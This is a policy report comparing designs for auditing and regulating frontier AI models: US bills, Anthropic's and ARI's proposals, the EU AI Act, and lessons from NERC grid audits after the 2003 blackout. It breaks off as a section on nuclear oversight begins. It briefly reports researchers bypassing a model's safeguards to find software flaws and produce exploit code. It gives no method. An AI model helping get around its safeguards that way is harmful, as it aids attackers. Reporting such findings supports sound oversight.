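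Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. In mid-July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's similar proposal. Sacks was less enthusiastic about government approval of models, and described America as "tying itself in knots" while China caught up.

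The administration had apparently not announced a decision on Bessent's plan by early December. The September accord did not create a standards body. Thomas thinks the president could build on voluntary cooperation without waiting for Congress. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could sponsor an agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability, and then buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would still need a statute.

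## The case for government standards with power to fine or block

If binding rules need a statute anyway, Congress could skip the industry body and give the power to a public authority, which would employ or license the examiners.

### Why promises may not last

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal rules. The plan objects that developers can revise their own safety commitments at will. xAI and Anthropic have both done so. Anthropic did it because it saw little sense in being bound when its competitors were not. A law would bind those competitors too. It would also attach consequences to an auditor's findings, which private auditors cannot do.

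Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic would be among those regulated, argues mainly from timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, partly to collect evidence for better rules later.

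Amodei thinks that evidence now exists. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could use their cyber skills to threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He believes that biological risks may soon follow, and risks from AI systems acting on their own shortly after that. He worries that governments are at least a year late. A model that finds serious software flaws shows that some models need safeguards, but an agency also has to know when those safeguards are good enough, and his evidence that tests can establish this is weaker.

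### The aviation model

Amodei wants an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airlines cannot fly a new American airliner design until the FAA certifies that it meets published safety standards. The agency can also ground a design already in service, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

Under Amodei's version, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment led it to judge the risk unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

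In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed detailed rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Each covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the developer's own risk estimate. The review would be compulsory and would judge adequacy. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highest-rated ones.

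Anthropic recommends fines for skipping an evaluation, failing to publish a framework or failing to report an incident. They would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. On blocking, it offers a menu of options. One would let an agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or had a stake in the result.
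- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

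That last restriction would effectively leave the decision to the evaluator. If government scientists thought a model was dangerous but a properly qualified evaluator and the developer did not, the agency could not block it. The FAA is not restricted in this way. It also has detailed standards built up over decades of flights and accidents, whereas Anthropic's framework leaves evaluators to decide what counts as a "significant" risk.

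### Blocking without a standard: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government restricted two developers' models in June 2026 without any published standard. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that Trump's order of 2 June on voluntary testing ruled out mandatory licensing and gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and a threshold for the models it would cover. The threshold was therefore not due until August.

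Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

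The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

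Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two powers behind it, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and one to require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Using them this way was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

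The restrictions ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Under the conditions listed in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign users.

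OpenAI received a request, not an order, and launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this a long-term practice but accepted it as the fastest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks. The company called its cooperation voluntary, so it had no formal order to challenge.

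The government had acted against Anthropic three days after a release, so it could move fast. But it gave neither company a standard to meet, as Dean Ball complained at the time. He called the order against Anthropic "simply cartoonish". According to another issue of *The Weekly Inference*, security experts led by Alex Stamos argued that the order deprived defenders of the best models without a real risk to justify it.

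ARI concludes from the episode that clear rules should replace ad hoc intervention. Opponents of government control can fairly read it as a warning about how officials would use a blocking power, but ARI's reading is more convincing because officials blocked the models without any AI statute and could do so again. A law could at least require reasons, deadlines and a hearing. Even Anthropic, after losing its main new product for 18 days, asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

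### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created a national licensing system for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that examine AI developers. The director of CAISI would have licensed and overseen them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

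A discussion draft in Congress would require every developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

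According to a Q&A from Trahan's office, the IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The safety rules are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to Obernolte's office. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI, would license the IVOs.

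The bill would require a yearly compliance audit of "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. The audit would be much like the one in Illinois, except that auditors would have an express right to speak to staff and examine systems. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an IVO to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate.

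Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. The IVO would also need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Each would-be IVO would propose its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would license it only if the whole plan were adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had recommended sufficient fixes that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems at the developers that pay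 them.

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, is very large, and its IVO finds that half the tools were disconnected during the cyber test. The IVO sends its report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Alder cannot get the findings toned down first. Alder has 14 days to explain how it plans to fix the problem, and the IVO then has seven more days to judge whether the plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must send that judgement to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

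Alder could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a deadline. But the bill sets no separate fine for failing to repair the test, so Alder would be liable only if the fault also breached its framework or another duty. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

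When a catastrophe is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

Developers could demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, which would have to justify its order. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the department issued a final one. Commerce could therefore impose another outage as long as Fable's before a judge considered whether the evidence supported the order.

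The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which government lawyers could argue is a different ground.

Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill by 1 December and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

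The July text would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones the July text would override. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

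### ARI's phased plan

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers almost from the start. ARI would begin with government examiners, because it thinks that no healthy market for these verifiers exists and that one may never develop. Federal teams would test the models, and a standing team, like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices.

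Private verifiers (IVOs) would join later, one risk at a time, once an official certified that there were enough competent ones. Each developer would then be examined by the government and by an IVO of its choice. In the last phase, two IVOs would examine each risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator. Federal examiners would keep a share of the work throughout, so they could repeat an IVO's tests and notice if the IVO was too lenient.

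ARI would let IVOs check only whether a developer follows its own framework. The government would always judge whether the framework meets minimum standards, which it would update on a fixed cycle. The updates could change the technical requirements but never reduce the margin of safety. Developers would also report each quarter how much of their research is done by AI systems, because automated research could make models improve faster than officials can revise the standards.

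Emergency orders under ARI's plan would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. In the Fable case, Commerce would have had to seek a judge's approval by 15 June. This rule protects developers much better than the FRONTIER Act does, and the government could still act at once.

The two proposals also differ on when verifiers can be sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct. Firms might otherwise refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners check the same things, but would withdraw it once the public depends on the IVO's findings. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO some reason to be careful, but does not compensate people harmed by the IVO's negligence.

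### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already gives regulators the power to fine developers and block models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it (including through deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

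The Act authorised the European Commission to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without first showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

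The Act itself does not require outside evaluators, but developers who sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many companies.

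### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who examines, and how often | Fines | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, with agency guidance | Independent evaluator, regularly; risk reports every six months | Rise with global revenue | Several options, including through a court |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer, above federal minimums | CAISI-licensed IVO, every six months | Up to $1 million a day | Injunctions for breaches |
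| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, above federal minimums; IVO proposes tests | Auditor, yearly; licensed IVO at least every six months for the largest | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
| ARI's plan | Government | Government continuously, joined later by IVOs | Amount left open | 72-hour orders, then a court |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Legislators, with detail in the Code | Developer, plus outside evaluators under the Code; Commission when it chooses | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

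### Premature rules

The most common objection is that detailed rules written now would soon be wrong. Amodei held this view until recently. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that the Act avoids this problem by setting a goal and leaving the methods to competing verifiers. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the Act for licensing IVOs instead of writing technical standards into law.

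This keeps the law flexible, but a developer still needs to know what its IVO will accept, and could look for a lenient one. ARI's regulator would set one standard for all developers, so a mistake in it would affect them all. As a precaution, ARI would have the system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Trade secrets

Developers worry that examiners will leak what they see. The FRONTIER Act would let a very large developer impose security rules on its IVO, as long as the rules are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The developer could redact the public report, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could still read the full report, which the Illinois law does not guarantee, and the Under Secretary could review any redaction that seemed excessive. These provisions deal reasonably well with disclosure to competitors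 but do less about espionage, which Nguyen and colleagues also feared at a FINRA-style body.

### Agency capacity

The agency might also lack the staff to do the job. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, CAISI's current budget would pay for 15 of them, with nothing left for computing power. The Great American AI Act draft addressed this with more money and higher pay. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the later bill establishes its Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions, then gives that official many regulations to write. The bill sets no budget for this work, and its only fees would cover the register of developers.

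ARI replies that government can sustain enough expertise, for instance through the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It expects the volume of examinations to be the harder problem. That may be true with enough funding, but ARI's plan needs far more federal staff at the start than the FRONTIER Act does. If Congress passed the plan without funding it, developers would be legally required to undergo examinations that nobody was available to carry out.

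### Missing measurements

Even a regulator with enough staff would need a way to measure danger. After the Fable episode, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed scale for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and strengthen it as evaluators improve.

Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right. Commerce would then have had to explain why it disagreed with the score or leave Fable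 online. But several of the companies writing the scale also sell the models it would cover, so a regulator would need to test the scores independently before basing a fine or a ban on them.

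## Can audits come before standards? The electricity grid after the 2003 blackout

The five positions differ partly over whom to trust, but much of the dispute is about facts. Five questions matter most:

- Can audits begin before anyone has settled the standards?
- Does a review of readiness make an organization safer?
- Do auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them?
- Do compulsory audits change what companies do?
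- Can auditors see and measure enough inside an AI developer?

The case for starting audits now depends on whether audits can come before standards. Dean Ball expects that auditors will learn which practices work and that proper standards will follow within a few years. Defenders of the White House accord hope for much the same. The closest precedent is the North American electricity grid. After a huge blackout in August 2003, the industry's voluntary rule-maker began auditing grid operators within about six months, while it was still rewriting its rules and had no legal power to enforce them. Binding standards took effect in 2007.

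### Voluntary rules and a blackout

On 14 August 2003, up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. When several lines touched the trees and shut off, the company's operators did not grasp how weak their system had become. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours, gave the operators little useful help. The problems built up for hours until another line failed at 4:06 p.m. Over the next eight minutes, more than 500 generating units and 400 transmission lines shut down.

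Written rules already covered much of this. Power companies had formed the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) after a blackout in 1965, and it had issued voluntary operating policies and planning standards for its members. NERC's investigators found that companies had broken several of these rules and that the violations contributed directly to the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy, for example, failed to bring its system back to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line, and did not warn other companies of the emergency. NERC's findings appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Grid Stability and Offsite Power Issues* (2004). The commission held the briefing because nuclear plants depend on the grid for safe shutdown.

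The rules were also incomplete. Operators disagreed about what the policies required, and NERC had no standard for trimming trees. Some operators had poor tools and training without clearly violating any rule.

In October 2003, before the investigation had finished, NERC asked 168 grid operators to review their own practices and report back. Most ran a control area, a territory where one operator balances generation and demand. The rest were reliability coordinators, which oversee several control areas. Almost all of the 166 that replied considered themselves compliant.

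Most of them may have been right, but NERC had little means of knowing. Its chief executive, Michehl Gent, told a Senate hearing that NERC audited organizations that wanted to become new control areas but had exempted the existing ones (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Blackout in the Northeast and Midwest*, 2004).

Senator Maria Cantwell told the same hearing that a NERC panel and a government task force had each concluded in 1997 that the rules should be mandatory. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but it never became law. Gent believed that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had acted earlier. He had an interest in the legislation, which would have given an organization like his the power to enforce its rules, but the violations his investigators found make his claim plausible.

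### What the auditors did

NERC's board adopted 14 recommendations on 10 February 2004, one of which strengthened its compliance checks. Regional councils had to report significant violations to NERC, at first within a month and soon within 48 hours. NERC also adopted 38 templates for measuring compliance with its existing rules. NERC still could not fine anyone. If a company ignored a deadline for correcting a violation, the board could only ask government regulators for help.

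Another recommendation created the readiness audits. The board reasoned that standards could not prescribe every aspect of reliable operation, and that minimum standards were "a threshold, not a target for performance". Auditors would therefore visit each control area and reliability coordinator every three years and judge whether it could cope with an emergency. Gent told the senators he expected these audits to be NERC's most effective measure.

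One difference was that compliance audits looked back at possible violations, while readiness audits looked ahead to how an operator would perform under difficult conditions (U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*, 2004). An operator with no violations all year might have avoided them only because nothing had gone wrong.

NERC and its regional councils ran the audits together. The regions supplied lists of volunteer auditors, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Staff from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, joined the teams. By 30 June 2004 they had audited 23 organizations, starting with the largest and including FirstEnergy. They planned 25 more by the end of the year.

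NERC based its baseline criteria for auditing control areas on the procedure it already used to certify new ones, and regions could add their own criteria. For reliability coordinators, the auditors examined plans, procedures, tools, staff qualifications and training. The board told auditors to examine operators' actual practice as well as written documents. It also required at least five days a year of emergency training and drills for everyone who ran the grid in real time, and gave auditors access to the training records.

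NERC's *Rules of Procedure* (2008) describe the mature programme, whose audits NERC by then called "evaluations". NERC chose and trained each team. A company could object to a team member, and NERC would consider, for instance, whether that person had worked for the company in the past three years or had a financial interest in it.

The team then sent questionnaires to the company and to the neighbouring operators that the company routinely dealt with. The neighbours had good reason to answer carefully, because a failure at the company could spread to them. On site, the team interviewed staff, read documents and observed the control room's tools and procedures. It presented its preliminary findings before leaving.

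The company could correct factual errors in the draft report, and NERC posted the final version on its website. The company decided what to redact, much as developers will under Illinois's law, and could publish its own comments. It then had to publish a plan that answered each recommendation and set out a timetable. It could reject a recommendation if it documented its reasons, and NERC tracked progress on the ones the company accepted.

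NERC also published "Examples of Excellence", practices that worked exceptionally well and that other operators could copy. Electricity Forum's *NERC commends IESO's compliance with reliability* reports that a readiness audit identified several at Ontario's grid operator. Publishing these examples gave well-run companies something to gain from an audit and showed other companies how to do better than the minimum the rules required.

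If the team saw signs of a violation, it reported them to NERC's compliance staff, within 24 hours if the danger was immediate, and left them out of the public report. NERC could audit the same company's compliance at the same time, but only with different people. This separated advice from accusations, but it also meant that the public could not tell from a readiness report whether the team had found a violation.

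### How binding standards followed

NERC rewrote its standards while the audits were under way. In 2004 it planned to replace all its operating policies and planning standards with a clearer set, in which each standard had its own measure of compliance, by February 2005. The American and Canadian officials who reviewed progress that August thought the two efforts reinforced each other, since auditors need clear rules and rule-writers need to know how companies operate.

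The audits' contribution to the text of the standards is harder to establish. In 2004 NERC began work on new standards for managing vegetation near power lines, calculating how much current a line can carry, and training operators. The blackout investigators had already identified all three subjects. The readiness audits gave NERC a wider view of how operators worked, but for these early standards NERC learned more from the blackout itself.

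NERC's handling of trees comes closest to measuring first and writing rules later. In February 2004 its board decided to start by counting how often trees knocked out high-voltage lines. It held off on setting a tree-trimming standard because vegetation varies so much across the continent. Counting these outages had worked well in the western states since the blackouts there in 1996. If monitoring failed to reduce them, NERC would consider setting minimum distances between trees and wires.

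The first annual count was due in March 2005, but by May 2004 David Nevius, a senior vice president at NERC, had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that NERC was already developing an enforceable standard with experts in the field. By mid-2009, three companies had received penalties of $50,000 to $180,000 for violating it. Public pressure after the blackout had cut the learning period short, and the same could easily happen after a disaster involving AI.

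Congress made reliability standards legally binding through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required FERC to certify a single organization to write and enforce them for the whole American grid. FERC would approve each standard or send it back, and could demand a standard on a new subject. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and in March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted. Enforcement began on 18 June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

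Binding standards came a little over three years after the first readiness audits, so Ball's estimate that standards could follow audits within a few years is realistic in at least one case. But NERC started with decades of operating experience, a set of written rules and a certification procedure, so its auditors had criteria to apply before any standards were binding. An AI auditor with only a developer's own framework has much less to work from.

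The move from audits to standards also depended on a law, which the audits did not guarantee. In 2004 Gent warned the senators that chief executives were cooperating because the blackout was still fresh, and that priorities would shift and people would move on. He wanted a statute to keep the work going after that happened. The White House accord relies on the same kind of attention and sets no deadline for replacing voluntary audits.

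### What became of the readiness audits

The readiness programme ended soon after binding standards arrived. In August 2008, NERC proposed to stop funding it after the first quarter of 2009 and to cut all 8.5 of its full-time posts. The compliance and enforcement staff would grow by five, to 31. NERC had intended to keep the programme but changed its mind after companies commented on a draft budget.

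Its reasons were that the evaluations were becoming less valuable, that its resources should go to standards and compliance, and that its new role as an enforcer might conflict with its role as an adviser. It suggested that others, such as a forum of transmission companies, could take over the evaluations.

FERC was not persuaded. Its *Order Conditionally Accepting 2009 Business Plan and Budget* (2008) called the evaluations an essential part of NERC's duties under the 2005 Act. FERC noted that companies had carried out or were carrying out 3,200 recommendations, and that 98% of those answering a questionnaire had found the visits beneficial. It also objected to handing the work to a private group that was not accountable under the Act. An advisory body for the western states added that the forum consisted mainly of large companies and that its strict confidentiality rules would make lessons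 hard to share.

These figures are good evidence that companies took the visits seriously, but weaker evidence that the grid became safer. A company can find a visit useful even if it prevents no outages, and many of the 3,200 recommendations may have been minor.

FERC dismissed the conflict of interest as unsupported, perhaps too quickly. Before June 2007, an engineer who admitted a mistake to a readiness team risked some embarrassment. After that, the team had to report any sign of a violation to colleagues who could seek a fine. Using separate staff would not have removed that risk, and a cautious company lawyer would have told the engineer to say less.

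NERC stood by its decision. FERC (2009) accepted parts of NERC's reply on the budget and rejected others, but the evaluations still ended. NERC later removed most of the programme from its rules. The forum of transmission companies became independent of NERC and continued with confidential peer reviews.

NERC's experience is relevant to proposals that combine the two kinds of audit, such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to undergo both a compliance audit and an assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate. Making the assessment compulsory protects it better than NERC's budget protected its readiness reviews. But an agency short of staff would still have to choose which work to prioritize, as NERC did, and it would be criticized more for missing legal deadlines than for failing to give advice.

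### The first years of enforcement

NERC soon had more violations than it could handle. By October 2008 it had identified over 1,400 alleged violations of the binding standards but had sent FERC penalty notices covering only 105. It and its regional bodies had also opened 12 investigations into possible violations and finished none. FERC was particularly concerned about the unfinished investigations because grid disturbances are often symptoms of deeper problems.

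Most violations in the penalty notices NERC had filed by mid-2009 were failures to keep required documents. A missing maintenance record may mean that nobody did the maintenance, or only that somebody lost a form. Under a pass-or-fail rule, either one is a violation that needs a case file.

Compliance audits could be narrow. In the first formal audit of Ontario's grid operator under the new regime, in late 2007, the team checked four standards on transmission planning and found the operator fully compliant. The manager of the regional audit programme praised the operator's documents as "precisely laid out". An earlier readiness audit had assessed more broadly how well prepared the operator was.

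Fines were far below the legal maximum. Of the 64 penalty notices that NERC had filed by June 2009, 54 carried no fine, mostly because the violations dated from the first six months, when FERC had told NERC to concentrate on serious cases. The largest fine was $250,000. The two highest went to companies that were late in certifying that they had fixed earlier violations. In a bulk filing that FERC (2009) reviewed in a November order, eight companies settled 23 violations for a total of $91,000, or about $4,000 per violation. The filing closed other cases with a short form and no fine.

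Low fines do not prove that enforcement was weak, since a utility may care more about its reputation with regulators than about a $4,000 fine. But the backlog shows that when dozens of standards become enforceable on the same day, staff can end up spending their time on whatever is easiest to find and record.

FERC and NERC spent years correcting this. In March 2012, FERC accepted a simpler procedure for minor problems, under which a company fixed the problem and NERC recorded it without a penalty. In February 2015, FERC approved a broader change that let auditors decide what to examine based on the risk a company posed and the strength of its internal controls. The change also let companies with good controls log minor problems themselves.

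*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a law article on the system's first 20 years, describes this as a move from rigid, bright-line rules to more flexible, risk-based frameworks, with federal oversight still in place. NERC later told its regional bodies to assess every company's assets and risks continually, instead of concentrating on companies due for an audit every three years.

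NERC had thus returned to something like the judgement its readiness teams had used in 2004, but now with legal powers. It probably could not have started there, because auditors who decide which violations matter need to know which ones have led to trouble in the past, and by 2012 NERC had several years of cases to learn from. Illinois has anticipated part of the problem by asking whether an AI developer has "substantially complied" and requiring auditors to explain only material deviations, but nobody yet has a record of past cases showing which deviations at an AI developer are material.

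### Did the grid become more reliable?

The American and Canadian officials concluded in August 2004 that the first year's work had significantly reduced the risk of blackouts. They gave no measurement of the reduction, and one year of data would hardly have been enough to produce one. North America has had no blackout as large as the 2003 one since then, which is encouraging but weak evidence because such events are rare. The Northeast went 38 years between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, and the rules were voluntary for nearly all of that time.

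Smaller blackouts still occurred under the binding standards. In September 2011, a cascading outage cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and north-western Mexico. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants and left millions of Texans without electricity, many of them for days.

The Texas failure illustrates the limits of audits and advice without a standard. After an earlier freeze in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC had recommended that power plants protect their equipment against cold. NERC issued voluntary guidance, which only some plants followed. Binding standards on preparing for cold weather took effect only in 2023, more than a decade after staff had correctly diagnosed the problem. The grid's other binding standards did not help, because none of them required plants to protect their equipment against cold.

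The law professors Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman make a more general criticism in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024). They argue that industry self-regulation may have made sense when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the power system, but makes less sense now that those companies compete with newer ones and the grid depends increasingly on wind and solar power. In their view, the established companies have the most influence over the rules and may lack the expertise or incentives that a changing grid requires. They want stronger public control over reliability.

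Their argument suggests that an industry body can write competent rules for the technology its members already use and still be slow to deal with new risks, though it does not show that NERC's standards made the grid less safe. Such slowness would be a more serious weakness in AI, where most of the danger is expected to come from models nobody has built yet.

### Copying NERC for AI

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, argues in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Congress should let the AI industry write and enforce its own standards, while a technically competent agency approves them and asks for new ones. Under his proposal, the Frontier Model Forum could become the AI equivalent of NERC. The structure resembles the FINRA model, but Covino's argument for it is mainly political. He thinks Republicans and industry would block a traditional regulator,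 and notes that a bill for a similar body to write cybersecurity rules for water utilities had Republican sponsors and industry support.

Covino expects critics to object that standards would be lax and that companies would capture their own regulator. In response, he proposes strong government oversight and a role for civil society. He admits that the grid's system evolved over decades and that nobody is ready for an AI version today, but he would go ahead anyway because he considers the stakes too high to wait for a perfect solution.

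NERC's funding model, which Covino does not discuss, would be worth copying. Electricity users pay for NERC through charges based on how much power each area consumes. In 2009, American users paid about $104 million for NERC and its regional bodies, and NERC's own share came to seven millionths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour. No single utility could threaten to withhold its contribution. Mark Thomas's proposed levy on computing power would work similarly.

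Other features would be hard to reproduce. Before NERC had a tree standard, it could already count the lines that trees had knocked out, and everyone agreed that a lower number was better. AI has no comparable count, because a test score depends on how hard the testers tried, and a dangerous ability may cause no visible incident until somebody uses it. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require may eventually help, but serious incidents should be rare, and it would be hard to learn from a few of them which precautions work.

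NERC also drew its auditors from other utilities. Neighbouring utilities mostly served different territories, shared the consequences of a failure and had few valuable secrets. FERC had also promised to let them recover prudent spending on reliability from their customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one could learn valuable research secrets during a week inside another. An AI audit body would therefore need its own staff of examiners, which would take longer to build than a pool of volunteers.

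The three-year audit cycle suited an industry whose lines and power stations last for decades. A readiness team returning to a control room after three years would usually have found much of the same equipment. If a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, a team on the same schedule would miss about nine releases between visits.

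## Does review for readiness and excellence work? Nuclear power and spaceflight

NERC dropped its readiness audits in 2009, partly because it feared that advising companies would conflict with fining them. The American nuclear industry has avoided that conflict since 1979 by having separate organizations do the two jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, enforces the legal minimum. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators fund, judges how well each plant performs above that minimum. INPO's record is probably the best available evidence on whether such reviews make an organization safer.

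### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously.

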